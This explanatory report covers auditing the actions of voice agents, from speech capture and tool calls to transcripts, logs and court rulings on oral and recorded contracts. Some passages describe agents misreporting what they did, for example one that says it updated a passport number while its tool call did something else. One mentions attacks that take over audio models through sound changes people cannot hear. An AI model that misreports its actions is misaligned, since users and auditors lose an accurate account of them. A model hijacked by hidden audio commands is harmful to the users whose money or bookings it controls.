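# Auditing what AI agents do on spoken instructions

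## How a spoken instruction becomes an agent's action

A voice agent is an AI system that takes spoken instructions and acts on them through other software, for example by buying, booking or sending something. Earlier voice assistants mostly answered questions, set timers and played music, and their mistakes did little harm. A voice agent can spend money or cancel a reservation, so people will sometimes disagree afterwards about whether it did what its user asked. Auditing such an action means using records to trace it back to the person who asked for it and the permission that person gave. Spoken instructions are harder to trace than typed ones because speech leaves no record unless someone makes one.

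Voice agents are widely used at the end of 2026, though much of the evidence comes from the companies that sell them. Amazon (2026) reports that hundreds of millions of customers use the new versions of its assistant Alexa, and that they talk to it two to three times more and ask it to do more complex things. In October the travel company eDreams ODIGEO announced that customers of Alexa+, the current version, would be able to find and book flights, hotels and rental cars by voice. Wilmot (2026), in *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday*, wrote that this would start "in the coming weeks". A planned link with Expedia would let travellers change an existing hotel stay with a spoken command, according to Travolution's *Amazon expands Alexa+ with four partners, including Expedia*. In November Google brought its assistant Gemini to Apple's in-car system, CarPlay. Daryanani (2026),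 in *Talk it through with Gemini, now on Apple CarPlay*, presents it as a tool for hands-free brainstorming, catching up on email and daily briefings.

Businesses also use voice agents to serve customers. *Voice Agents*, a survey by Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), describes a commercial product, Yuma, whose documentation shows an agent identifying a caller, getting a spoken yes and then changing an address, cancelling an order or paying a refund. McDonald's will start rolling out a system that takes drive-thru orders in the United States in 2027, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026).

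### Dana's flight

A fictional case illustrates most of the difficulties. Dana is driving with a passenger and tells the car's voice agent, "Move my Thursday flight to Portland, the early one, and keep it under four hundred." The passenger adds, "Yeah, do it." The agent books a flight to Portland, Maine, at a fare of $389. The airline adds a $140 change fee, so Dana pays $529. Dana objects that she meant Portland, Oregon, and a total under $400.

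If the agent also got every word right, the problem must come from a later step between Dana's voice and the airline's database.

The car's microphone picks up Dana, the passenger, road noise and the agent's own voice from the loudspeakers. Software filters out what it can, then has to estimate whether anyone is talking to the agent, and if so who, because the people in the car could just be chatting to each other about Portland.

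Many systems then turn the sound into text and pass it to a language model. Others feed the sound straight into a single model, which may never produce a full transcript of what Dana said. Either way, the system has to get from the words to an operation (change a flight) and its details (Thursday, Portland, early, under 400). Xu and colleagues point out that an error in one name or number can change the operation even when every other word is right. Correct words can also be ambiguous. Dana's sentence could ask for a new destination, or for an earlier departure on a flight that already goes to Portland. The agent took it as a change of destination.

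The agent then plans to find the reservation, search for flights, choose one and pay. To carry out this plan, it has to settle what the instruction left vague. The booking system needs an airport code, so the agent must enter either PWM for Portland, Maine, or PDX for Portland, Oregon. It must also interpret Dana's spending limit. If the search form has a field for the maximum fare, the agent enters 400 there, and nothing compares the change fee with the limit.

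The agent carries out the plan by making a tool call, a structured request to another program that names an operation and its details. For this, the link between eDreams ODIGEO and Alexa+ uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to outside data and services. The airline's system may accept the request, refuse it, time out or complete only part of it, for example by cancelling the old seat without issuing a new ticket. Xu and colleagues therefore distinguish between choosing a tool, running it, changing something in the outside system and making the change the user wanted, since each can happen without the next.

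Finally, the agent reports back. It may say "You're booked" because it checked the new reservation, or only because it assumes the request went through. In Dana's case, the agent could book the wrong trip and still report every detail of it accurately.

Test results are consistent with many errors occurring after the system has taken in the words. One benchmark in the survey gives voice agents 278 retail, airline and telecoms tasks and checks whether the database ends in the correct state. Models that process sound directly completed 31 to 51 per cent of the tasks at the first attempt with clean audio, and 26 to 38 per cent in realistic conditions. The loss from noise and natural speech is much smaller than the gap between clean audio and a perfect score, so better microphones would not have prevented most of the failures. Newer models may well do better.

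### Commitment

Xu and colleagues use the term "commitment boundary" for the point where a provisional interpretation of speech enters storage, becomes part of a plan or turns into a request that software can carry out. Other steps then depend on that interpretation. The agent can simply switch from one Portland to the other before this point, but a later change requires someone to cancel, undo or compensate for what was done. If the agent notes in its long-term memory that Dana flies to Maine, it has committed to an interpretation without buying anything, and the note may shape a booking months later.

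An agent can commit to an action at a different moment from when the speaker stops talking. An agent that waits for only a short pause cuts off slow speakers, and one that waits for a long pause feels sluggish, so some systems begin work early. One system in the survey predicts the end of a speaker's turn up to 2.56 seconds ahead. This cuts the average delay by about half a second but uses 28.4 per cent extra computation on guesses. Another, DuplexSLA, writes structured tool calls while the user is still speaking. On 900 test cases it averaged 85.56 per cent accuracy with a delay of 0.648 seconds, compared with 91.33 per cent and 2.77 seconds for a conventional chain of separate components.

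An agent can safely start work before the speaker finishes, as long as it can undo that work. Dana's agent could begin searching at the word "Portland" and narrow the search at "under four hundred" without doing any harm. But suppose Dana had added "Oregon, obviously" a second later, when the request had already gone to the airline. The agent might stop talking when Dana interrupts but not withdraw the request, which is a separate operation. Xu and colleagues cite tests on hesitant, self-correcting human speech in which a model committed to the speaker's first intention before the correction arrived.

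The system may also commit to an action well after the speaker stops talking, if it first has to work out who spoke or which city they meant. That interval is the natural time for a confirmation, a step before an action in which the agent tells the person what will happen and the person agrees. If the agent had asked, "Portland, Maine, $529 including a $140 change fee. Shall I book it?", it would probably have prevented this dispute, provided that Dana was the one who answered.

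The timing also determines whether the passenger played a part in the purchase. If the agent committed to it before the passenger said "yeah, do it", those words had no effect. If the agent was waiting for a go-ahead and took them for one, the passenger triggered a purchase with Dana's money. Nobody can tell which happened by listening to the audio, because only the agent's software can register when the agent committed.

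### Four questions

Several kinds of record could be relevant to Dana's complaint. A recording is stored audio of what people said. A transcript is a text version of speech, made by a person or a model, and may contain errors. An action log records what the agent did, with the time and exact details of each action. Here those details are the code PWM, the $389, the $140 and the airline's reply. Each record has a retention period, which is how long someone must or may keep it. If Dana complains after the recording's retention period has ended, a transcript may be the only remaining record of her words.

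People use these records to try to establish who spoke, what they said, what they authorised, and what the agent did. The first three questions have a long history. Kennedy (2023), in *Displaying and Evidencing Contract Terms in a Post-Visual Era*, an essay on contracts made without a screen or paper, notes that evidence of an agreement has to show the parties' identity, their authority to agree, and the agreement itself with its specific terms. The fourth question arises with agents because software now carries out the agreement and could have done something other than what was agreed.

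Identifying who spoke is a matter of attribution, which means linking an instruction or action to the person or system responsible for it. Voice matching can give evidence that Dana said the first sentence and somebody else said the second, but Xu and colleagues insist that it cannot show that either of them was entitled to give the order. The passenger might be a spouse who shares the account or a colleague getting a lift, and both would sound equally confident.

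Even a perfect recording, with every syllable clear and each voice labelled and timed, would establish only what Dana and the passenger said. Dana, the airline and the company behind the agent would agree on the words and still disagree about the booking, because "Portland" could mean either city and "under four hundred" could apply to the fare alone, which would allow a $389 fare, or cap the total at $400.

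So the recording does not settle what Dana authorised. Authorisation is permission from a person entitled to give it for an action within stated limits, and here the parties dispute the limits. Most of the evidence that could settle the dispute is not in the recording. It includes the destination on the old ticket, a meeting in Dana's calendar, the terms she accepted when she set up the agent, and any confirmation. Some of this evidence concerns what Dana had in mind, which is not quite the same as what she authorised. An agent can act reasonably on words that the speaker meant differently, and who then bears the cost is a legal question.

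Some products don't treat a spoken instruction as permission to pay. Square, a payments company, sells restaurants a kiosk that turns spoken requests into orders, but PYMNTS's *Block’s Dessa Fixes the Conversation, Not the Checkout* (2026) reports that customers pay at it by conventional methods. The customer therefore pays in a separate step, which leaves its own record.

An auditor can answer the last question, what the agent did, from the action log if it includes the airline's responses as well as the agent's requests. Xu and colleagues' list of questions about an agent's action also covers whether the speech was addressed to the agent, whether anyone can reverse the action, and what the agent told the user afterwards. That last item could matter a great deal to Dana, because her complaint looks weaker if the agent read out "Portland, Maine" straight after the booking and she let two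 days go by.

If Dana had typed the same sentence into an app, the message would be the record, with no need to record or transcribe speech, and the passenger's remark would not have reached the agent. Pressing "send" would mark the end of the instruction, and the account would suggest that Dana sent it, though someone else could have been using the phone. Kennedy gives the example of a text message offering an e-bike for $750 and a thumbs-up in reply, where the thread preserves both the price and the acceptance. Kennedy asks how people can track, retrieve and prove agreements made only by voice, and suggests, among other things, storing the audio and having the speaker confirm a few important terms aloud.

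Typing the instruction would have helped establish who gave it and what it said. It would not have settled which Portland Dana meant, because the name is just as ambiguous in text. But a screen can show the city, fare and fee together before the buyer taps a button, while a driver has to take them all in by ear.

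## Speech models and the transcripts they leave

Suppose the company behind Dana's voice agent answers her complaint with a transcript of what she said. The transcript looks like a message she typed, but some agents act directly on the audio without using the text.

### Cascades and direct models

A cascade is a chain of separate programs in which a speech recogniser turns sound into text, a language model decides what to do, and a third program speaks the reply. The language model never receives the sound, so errors are fairly easy to trace. If Dana said "Portland", the recogniser made the mistake when the transcript has "Poland", and the language model made it when the transcript is right but the agent searched for flights to Warsaw. Xu and colleagues see this as a strength of cascades, provided that someone can inspect the output of each stage. However, plain text drops tone of voice and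 overlapping speech, so the language model may have no sign that "yeah, do it" came from a passenger.

A direct model takes in sound and produces speech or tool calls without needing a transcript in between. OpenAI offers developers several such models through its Realtime service. According to the service's reference, transcription of the user's speech is off unless the developer turns it on. A separate process then writes the transcript, which OpenAI advises developers to treat as "guidance of input audio content rather than precisely what the model heard". OpenAI also warns that the transcript may arrive before or after the model's response.

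Such a transcript can mislead in two ways. If the model misheard Dana and the transcriber did not, the company's files will show a clear instruction followed by an inexplicable booking. If only the transcriber misheard her, a correct booking will look like a mistake. The developer Royi reported something like the second case in *Inaccurate Transcript Despite Correct Realtime Understanding*, a post on a forum for voice software. Part of the stored transcript was reportedly gibberish, although the model had apparently followed the conversation. This is one person's account, but it fits OpenAI's own warning.

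Developers can also give the transcriber a list of expected words. If an airline lists its destinations, the transcriber might write one of them when a customer mumbled something else, so the transcript would look cleaner but wouldn't be better evidence. Another option is to have the Realtime model write the transcript in a second pass, which OpenAI estimates can cost 3 to 20 times as much if the model also receives some earlier turns. That may bring the text closer to the model's original interpretation, but the model is still interpreting the audio anew.

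OpenAI's newer voice models blur the distinction between cascades and direct models. *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) describes a model that handles the conversation directly, supplies its own transcripts and can hand reasoning and tool calls to a separate text model. Developers choose between two modes. In one, OpenAI runs the text model and passes it the conversation. In the other, the message that starts the handover doesn't describe the task, and OpenAI tells developers to prepare the request from the transcript and whatever else their application has stored. The action then depends on the transcript, as it does in a cascade, even though the customer is talking to a direct model. Dana could have a sensible conversation about Oregon with the voice model while the text model booked Maine because "Oregon" was missing from the transcript.

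What a transcript proves depends on how the developer configured the product, so an auditor can't work it out from the product's name.

### Corrections that arrive too late

The timing of a correction matters as much as the wording. One of Realtime's methods for detecting the end of a turn waits, by default, for half a second of silence before the model starts to respond. If Dana had paused for a full second before adding "Oregon, obviously", the model would already have started responding to "Portland". A different setting uses the meaning of what was said to estimate whether the speaker has finished, and can wait up to eight seconds.

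Newer models are full-duplex, meaning they listen while they speak. OpenAI removed the separate turn detector from GPT-Live's audio path and says the model can decide many times a second whether to speak, listen, pause, interrupt or use a tool. Dana's correction would reach such a model even while the model was speaking, but OpenAI leaves it to the developer's application to finish or cancel work already under way.

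*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of late corrections. It uses 100 recordings of 12 people speaking naturally into ordinary microphones, with the usual hesitations and changes of mind. Six voice systems had to carry out the requests using mock tools for travel, finance, housing and shopping. A system passed only if it called exactly the right tools with exactly the right details.

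| System | Passed, all requests | Passed, self-corrected requests | Tool calls made before the speaker finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 60% | 58.8% | 10.8% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54% | 35.3% | 16.9% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49% | 47.1% | 17.9% |
| Cascade (Whisper and GPT-4o) | 45% | 17.6% | not reported |
| Grok | 43% | 29.4% | 41.6% |
| Ultravox | 41% | 35.3% | 23.2% |

Every system did worse on self-corrected requests than on the whole set, though for GPT-Realtime the difference is negligible. Lin and colleagues count 21 scenarios with self-corrections, but the scores look as if they were calculated out of 17, a sample so small that one recording would change a score by about six points.

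In one recording the speaker asks for a flight to Rome on 1 June, then changes the city to Milan and the date to 3 June. Gemini Live 3.1 called the search tool 2.27 seconds before the speaker finished and searched for Rome. The cascade also used Rome, because its recogniser finalised the text before the correction arrived and the language model never received the word "Milan". An auditor with only the two tool calls could not tell these failures apart.

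The recording of a conversation can also be a poor guide to what the agent did. Grok often called tools early while staying quiet, so the audio would not show that it had started. Gemini Live 3.1 produced no speech in 22 of the 100 scenarios but still called a tool in 86 per cent of them. Ultravox sent the right details for the Milan flight but said it would update the speaker's passport number.

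These models are already dated. Sierra's *𝜏-voice* reports that the best score on the 278 customer-service tasks described earlier rose from 30 per cent in August 2025 to 67 per cent in April 2026, against about 85 per cent for the best text models. Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, helped to create the test. The size of the gain is less certain than its direction, because *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* gives Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, the model behind Sierra's 67 per cent, only 52.1 per cent, as measured by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-Live-1, paired with its text model GPT-6 Astra, ranked first on a later version of the test. A successor, GPT-Live-1.1, became available to developers on 19 November, according to *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報.

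Better models will catch more corrections, but any agent that starts work before the speaker finishes can still start on the wrong thing. One remedy is for the agent to do only what every likely ending of the sentence would require. *SayWhen* (2026) gives the example of a caller who begins, "Could you check order W1234567 and tell me whether ...". The caller might want to track the order, return it, exchange it or cancel it, and in each case the agent can safely look it up.

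For actions that do change something, Hu and Wang (2026), in *RASSG*, propose starting early and cancelling in time. Their system launches a tool once three successive recognition results give the same details. It then keeps estimating the probability *p* that those details are wrong or about to change, using cues such as pauses and the recogniser's confidence. At the last moment when cancellation is still possible, it cancels if

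*C*<sub>wrong</sub> × *p* > *C*<sub>cancel</sub> + *D* × (1 − *p*),

where *C*<sub>wrong</sub> is the cost of letting a wrong action through, *C*<sub>cancel</sub> is the cost of cancelling, and *D* is the cost of the delay if the system throws away work that was correct. If a wrong booking costs ten times as much as either a cancellation or a delay, for instance, the system cancels once *p* passes about 18 per cent.

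Hu and Wang tested this on 1,200 synthetic recordings in which speakers corrected themselves. They counted how often an action with outdated details reached the point where it could no longer be cancelled, even if the system later completed the right one. This happened in 50 per cent of cases with a simpler early-start method and in 3.15 per cent with theirs. Waiting for the speaker to finish cut the rate to 0.58 per cent but took five seconds longer. The improvement was much smaller on Lin and colleagues' human recordings, where the rate was 57 per cent, compared with 65 to 86 per cent for the other early-start methods and 40 per cent when the system waited for the speaker to finish. Most of the remaining failures came from the small models that turned speech into a plan, which were often still wrong when the speaker had finished. The method also assumes that the agent has the time limit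 for cancelling. The researchers fixed that limit in advance in these simulations, but Dana's agent would have to get it from the airline.

Handling interruptions well is a separate skill from completing tasks. In a study by Xu and colleagues of 27 model configurations and six kinds of interruption, one system completed the most tasks and another recovered best from interruptions. The study's automated judges also agreed with one another more than with human raters, which is a reason for caution about scores that depend on them.

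### Wrong and invented words

Transcripts also contain ordinary recognition errors, which are more common for some groups of speakers. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, ran recorded interviews through commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 35 per cent for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers.

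Other errors are harder to spot because the text reads well. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's Whisper speech recogniser as it stood in 2023. About 1 per cent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38 per cent of these were harmful, for example because they introduced violence. They were more common when recordings had longer stretches without speech. This put people with aphasia at a disadvantage, because the language disorder often causes long pauses.

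Neither set of figures describes the systems on sale at the end of 2026. OpenAI now offers newer transcription models and will shut down the version of Whisper called whisper-1 in February 2027. Whisper is still in use, however. Lin and colleagues used it in the cascade they tested, and Hu and Wang also used it.

Unequal performance persists in at least some direct models. In *τ-Voice*, which introduced the 278-task test, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) found that accents reduced performance more than background noise or interruptions did. With accented speech, xAI's model performed 38 per cent worse than it did with clean American speech, while Google's was nearly unaffected. The accents were synthetic, so the exact figures may not apply to real callers, but the difference between companies suggests that developers can avoid much of the loss.

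Average error rates can also hide the mistakes that matter most. Xu and colleagues cite research on clinical speech that switches between languages, in which recognisers got many of the medically important words wrong even though overall accuracy looked acceptable.

The effect of text invented by the transcriber depends on the design. In a cascade, the agent receives an invented "book it" as part of its instruction and may well obey it. With a direct model and a separate transcriber, the agent never receives those words, but the company may later present them as proof that Dana agreed. People whose speech the transcriber handles badly would then have weaker evidence in a dispute as well as getting worse service.

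### Who was speaking

OpenAI's documentation refers to whatever the application sends from the microphone as "user audio". For an agent in a car, that can include speech from Dana, her passenger and the radio. A transcript without speaker labels could present all three as the words of one user.

Several techniques can help separate them. Diarisation divides a recording by speaker, so it can show that two people talked and when, but not who they were. Speaker verification compares a voice with a stored sample and estimates whether they match. A third technique estimates whether the speech was meant for the agent. Each can make mistakes. In one of Ray and colleagues' simulated calls, the customer said "Give me a moment" to somebody else and the agent replied, "Sure, take your time." OpenAI's model in that study, released in February 2026, responded to every turn that called for an answer but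 scored only 6 per cent for ignoring sounds and remarks it should have ignored. OpenAI has since advertised better handling of background noise in GPT-Live-1.

Broadcast speech is hard to filter out because it can be loud, clear and phrased as a command. Software can subtract the agent's own voice from the microphone signal because it has a copy of what it played. It usually has no copy of what is on the radio, so it has to recognize a broadcast by the voice, the direction of the sound or the content.

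Voice-matching software turns each voice into a set of numbers, measures how similar the sets are, and accepts the speaker if the similarity passes a threshold. A low threshold can accept people who sound like an authorized user, while a high one can reject that user when she has a cold. The log should therefore include the similarity score and the threshold as well as the decision.

Cloned voices weaken this evidence further, because they are made to sound like the original. Researchers have built detectors for fake speech, and Xu and colleagues mention a 2019 public test of them, but a good score on that test is weak evidence that a detector can catch voices cloned with newer tools. They also cite attacks that take control of audio models by altering a sound in ways people can't hear, so someone who listened to the recording afterwards would notice nothing wrong.

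Voice matching is therefore fairly good evidence of who spoke when nobody had a reason to cheat. It is much weaker when Dana claims that a stranger imitated her to spend her money, so an agent that can make large purchases needs some other proof of identity.

### What to store

To reconstruct the agent's decision, an auditor needs the sound that the model received, which may differ from the sound at the microphone. OpenAI's service can filter out noise before the audio reaches the model, and a filter that removes road noise could also remove a quiet word. The simplest solution is to store the original sound and the filter settings. In a long conversation, the service may also drop the oldest messages, so that the model can no longer use them. If Dana had mentioned her $400 limit at the start of a long drive, the recording would contain the limit even if the model no longer had access to it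 when the agent paid.

Records of the agent's speech need similar care. In *Managing GPT-Live sessions*, OpenAI advises developers to track the transcript, the audio actually played and the progress of background work separately. The agent may generate the sentence "Portland, Maine, $529 including a $140 change fee", but if Dana interrupts after "Portland", she never hears the state or the price. A transcript of the full sentence would then be false evidence that the agent had confirmed those details with her.

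Each transcript should include the name of the speech model that wrote it, the settings and keywords, and a note of whether the agent used it. If the text changed as more speech came in, the version that matters is the one the language model received.

The log should also record the exact versions of the model and any text model behind it. Counting on rerunning the model later is risky. OpenAI plans to shut down the original gpt-realtime on 20 January 2027, so nobody will be able to run Dana's December recording through it in the spring. Even while a model is available, a second run may give a different answer.

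The agent's software should log when the agent commits to an action, using the same clock as the recording. Suppose the agent sent the booking at 14:02:09 and Dana said "Oregon, obviously" at 14:02:10. A transcript without times would put her correction in the same paragraph as her request, making it look as if the agent had ignored it. Log labels can be confusing because OpenAI's documentation describes audio as "committed" when it is ready for processing, which may happen well before the agent buys anything.

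Finally, the action log should include every tool call, even those the agent cancelled or replaced, because a wrong booking can incur a fee even if a correct one follows. With a direct model, the tool call may also be the first written record of how the model interpreted the speech. The transcript has "Portland", as Dana said, and only the airport code PWM in the tool call shows that the agent chose Portland, Maine.

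## Oral promises in court, taped and untaped

Dana signed nothing when she asked to move her flight, but that alone would rarely excuse her from paying, because most spoken agreements are binding. In *Blue v. Ashley*, an English judgment about a bonus promised in a pub, Leggatt (2017) explains that people can generally make a contract just by talking. They must agree on reasonably certain terms, intend the agreement to be legally binding, and give something in exchange for the promise (called "consideration"). United States law is broadly the same. The lack of a written record makes a contract harder to prove, and between business people it may suggest that they never made one.

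The main exceptions go back to the Statute of Frauds, which the English Parliament passed in 1677. The parties to a lawsuit could not then testify in the common-law courts, so someone could invent a debt and have a friend swear to it, and the supposed debtor could not testify in reply. Parliament responded by requiring a signed document for certain contracts, including sales of land, promises to pay another person's debt, and agreements that would not be performed within a year. England has since dropped most of the list. American states kept much of it, and nearly all also require a written record for sales of goods worth $500 or more, which would include the $750 e-bike in Kennedy's example.

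A signed document gives a court evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's memory or honesty, and signing makes people pause before they commit themselves. Stegall, writing for the Kansas Supreme Court in 2018, described the purpose of that state's rule requiring a signed document as preventing fraud. But a rule meant to stop people inventing promises also helps people escape oral promises they really made. A recording strengthens this objection because good audio makes an invented promise much less likely, though it does less to show that the speaker paused to think.

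### A secretly taped bonus

In *Barbara Lucinda Sawyer v. Melbourne Mills, Jr* (Noble, 2009), a Kentucky court had to decide whether a tape could replace a signed document. Mills, a lawyer, earned large fees in 2001 from a settlement over the diet drugs fen-phen. Sawyer had worked for him on and off and said she had suggested the lawsuit. He had orally promised her a bonus if one of his class actions ever paid off. She received $1,300, or two weeks' wages.

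On 25 June 2001 Sawyer and her husband invited Mills to their art studio and secretly taped the conversation. They asked for $1 million plus $65,000, the value of a luxury car. Mills agreed to the total but refused to pay it all at once, so they settled on $10,000 a month. He confirmed to the Sawyers' lawyer by phone that he had agreed to a bonus, and over the following months he paid $165,000. He then refused to sign the contract the lawyer had drafted.

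Mills admitted that the voice on the tape was his. The jury found that he and Sawyer had reached an agreement and awarded her the remaining $900,000. The trial judge overturned the verdict, and the Kentucky Supreme Court upheld the judge's decision.

Much of the court's reasoning concerned Kentucky's one-year rule rather than the tape. The rule requires a signed writing if the parties did not expect to complete the agreement within a year, even if they could have. Mills had enough money to pay immediately, but he had rejected a lump sum, and the draft contract spread the payments over 107 months. Many other American courts apply the one-year rule only when the contract could not possibly be performed within a year, so they require a signature less often.

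Sawyer also had a problem with consideration, because she had finished the work before Mills promised her the $1,065,000. A promise to reward past work is usually not binding, since the person who did the work gives nothing new in return. Sawyer kept working for Mills afterwards, but he paid her separately for that work. A signature on the draft contract would not by itself have solved this problem.

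Sawyer argued that the tape was a signed writing under E-SIGN, the federal statute on electronic records and signatures. The court agreed that the tape was an "electronic record", which E-SIGN defines broadly enough to include anything people create or store electronically, but not that Mills had signed it. An electronic signature is a sound, symbol or process that someone attaches to or associates with a record "with the intent to sign the record". Mills could not have intended to sign a tape he knew nothing about, and Noble compared using his voice as a signature to forgery. Mills's refusal to sign the written draft also suggested that he had not meant the conversation to be the final contract. The signed cheques didn't help Sawyer, because they did not refer to any terms and could equally have been gifts.

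The tape was about as good as Sawyer could have hoped for as evidence of what Mills said. It is hard to argue that Mills needed protection from haste, since he was a lawyer who had agreed to a figure, confirmed the deal to another lawyer and started paying. But if Sawyer had won on this point, anyone with a hidden recorder could have turned a conversation into a signed contract.

### Recordings that people knew about

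Courts have been more willing to accept recorded speech when the speakers knew they were being recorded. Noble distinguished Sawyer's tape from one in a 1972 Colorado case, in which the parties had agreed that the recording would be their contract. In an earlier Kentucky case, a husband accepted a settlement under oath in front of a court reporter.

Kansas accepted spoken assent in similar circumstances. In the Kansas Court of Appeals case *In re Marriage of Takusagawa*, a divorcing couple had acknowledged a settlement after hearing its terms recited in court. Leben (2007), who wrote the opinion, recounts that the wife later claimed that she had been coerced and that the oral agreement could not transfer interests in real estate. The trial court had rejected the coercion claim after hearing evidence. The appeal court held that acknowledging the agreement on the record satisfied the requirement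 that such transfers be in writing. The parties did not have to sign anything, and a transcript would suffice even if it was prepared later.

Being in a courtroom served part of the purpose of a signature, because the couple could hardly have missed that they were making a formal commitment. Someone who says "yeah, do it" to a voice agent in a car may not think of that as signing anything, even if they know the agent stores the audio.

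In a recorded phone call in 1983, William Roosevelt told Anya Sonders, "All right I'll buy you a car." The majority of New York's Appellate Division held in *Sonders v. Roosevelt* (1984) that the recording was not a written memorandum "subscribed", or signed, by Roosevelt. Judge Kupferman dissented, arguing that a tape was permanent enough to serve the same purpose as a document. He pointed out that an Alabama court had treated a broadcast of a taped sermon as libel, which traditionally means written defamation. He also thought the promise did not have to be in writing, because Roosevelt could have bought the car within a year.

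In *Sonders v. Roosevelt* (1985), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, sided with the lower court's majority. It treated the car as part of an alleged agreement to support Sonders for life, and repeated that the tape was not a signed writing. Kupferman had a good answer to the worry that spoken words vanish, but a lasting record of speech is not a signature. Both rulings predate E-SIGN, so they do not settle how New York must treat a digital recording made with the intent to sign.

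New York has since lifted the one-year rule for "qualified financial contracts", such as currency trades and interest-rate swaps. Section 5-701 of its General Obligations Law lets a party enforce such a contract without a signed document if a recorded phone call or other electronic communication is sufficient evidence that the parties made it. Traders often make these deals by phone, and many of their firms have a separate duty to record the calls.

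### What the electronic transactions statutes settle

Under E-SIGN, which Congress passed in 2000 and which appears in *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, nobody can invalidate a contract, record or signature in interstate or foreign commerce solely because it is electronic. Exceptions include wills and divorce. Where the law requires something in writing, a court may also reject an electronic record if the people entitled to keep it cannot store and accurately reproduce it. A recording that Dana could play only once in an app might fail this test.

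The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted a similar statute, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. These statutes are based on a model law, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), known as UETA. Under the section of Kansas's version called *Legal recognition of electronic records, electronic signatures and electronic contracts*, an electronic record satisfies a law that requires writing, and an electronic signature satisfies a law that requires a signature. An audio file can therefore be a valid record, but someone who needs a signature still has to show that the speaker meant to sign.

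Section 9 of UETA attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act, which a party can prove "in any manner", including by showing how well a security procedure worked. A voice match, a PIN or an unlocked phone could all help to show that Dana gave an instruction, and a court would decide how much weight to give each. The record's legal effect depends on the context in which she made it, including any agreement between the parties.

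Both statutes also recognise contracts that software makes. The Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, the state's version of section 14 of UETA, lets two electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The airline and Dana could therefore have a contract even though no employee handled the booking and Dana never saw the code PWM. In the official comments on UETA, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws describes an electronic agent as a tool and says whoever uses it is generally responsible for the results. The Conference also anticipated that courts might need to revisit this view if software became more autonomous.

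Neither statute determines what happens when the software misunderstands its user. E-SIGN protects a contract made by an electronic agent only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", which Dana would dispute. Maine's version of UETA leaves the contract's terms to other applicable law, apart from a separate rule on correcting certain errors. A court would still have to interpret "Portland" and "under four hundred" in the ordinary way.

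### How far E-SIGN excludes speech

Section 7001(c) of E-SIGN covers information that another law requires a business to give a consumer in writing. The business may provide this information electronically if the consumer agrees after receiving certain explanations. It can't provide it in a phone call or recording, unless some other law allows this, because paragraph (c)(6) provides that an oral communication, or a recording of one, "shall not qualify as an electronic record". That rule applies only for "purposes of this subsection", so it isn't a ban on voice contracts, though it can look like one.

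Deborah Bradley bought a dental discount plan by phone in 2018. During the call she agreed to receive automated or prerecorded calls. When she asked what they would be for, the representative answered, "to keep you updated with any plan information". After her plan expired, the company left her ten prerecorded sales calls in under three months, trying to win her back. It made such calls to an estimated 57,240 former customers, and Bradley sued on behalf of them all.

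At that time, federal regulations required written consent for automated sales calls. The agreement had to tell customers that they were authorising such calls and did not have to agree in order to buy anything. In *Bradley v. DentalPlans.com* (2024), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland held that section 7001(c)(6) prevented the company from giving customers this information by voice. The judge explained in a footnote that customers could still consent and sign by voice, and that the rest of the agreement could be spoken. Even so, the judge found a genuine dispute about whether Bradley had intended her words to be a signature.

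On this reading, the exclusion applies to what a business must tell a consumer in writing, not to the consumer's spoken "yes". This fits the wording of the statute and is compatible with the Kentucky court's view that Sawyer's tape was an electronic record. But it is only one trial court's interpretation, and the federal appeals court declined to consider the question.

The company eventually won for a different reason. In *Bradley v. DentalPlans.com* (2026), the same judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland reconsidered the case after Supreme Court decisions had reduced the deference that courts owe to regulators. The telephone statute required only "prior express consent", which people can give aloud, so the regulator could not require written consent. Bradley's spoken agreement was enough, so the judge did not need to revisit E-SIGN.

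The result also shows that recorded consent may cover more than the purpose explained on the recording. Bradley asked what the calls were for and heard only about plan updates, but her consent covered sales calls as well. The judge reasoned that Congress had regulated how companies make these calls without distinguishing between reasons for making them. Other laws treat the scope of consent differently, so a court might still take Dana's spending limit into account. An auditor therefore has to know which law applies before deciding what a recording proves.

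### Authority to sign for someone else

Mills and Roosevelt made promises for themselves, whereas Dana asked an agent to deal with an airline for her. People can usually give another person this authority aloud. Kentucky's statute, for instance, accepts the signature of an "authorized agent", and the part that Noble quotes does not require the agent's authority to be in writing.

Some states require an agent's authority to be in writing when the contract itself must be. California requires this for any such contract, under what lawyers call the equal dignity rule. New York requires it for an agent who signs a contract to sell land. Without such a rule, a buyer could avoid the writing requirement by producing a friend who claimed to have the seller's permission to sign.

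Changing a flight doesn't require a signed document, so Dana could authorise it aloud. She should not count on buying a house that way. It is also unclear how the equal dignity rule would apply to a voice agent, because legislators wrote it for human agents, while UETA's drafters regarded software as its user's tool. If the software is only a tool, the important question is whether Dana signed the contract by using it. If the software is treated more like a human agent, a court might also look for written authority from her.

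### A £15 million conversation in a pub

In *Blue v Ashley*, unlike in Sawyer's case, nobody had recorded the promise. Jeffrey Blue was a consultant to Sports Direct, a British chain of sports shops, and Mike Ashley was its founder and main shareholder. On 24 January 2013 they met three investment bankers at a London pub. They discussed the company's share price, then about £4, and how Ashley might reward Blue if it doubled. The price passed £8 thirteen months later. Ashley paid Blue £1 million in May 2014, and Blue sued for another £14 million, claiming that Ashley had promised him £15 million in the pub.

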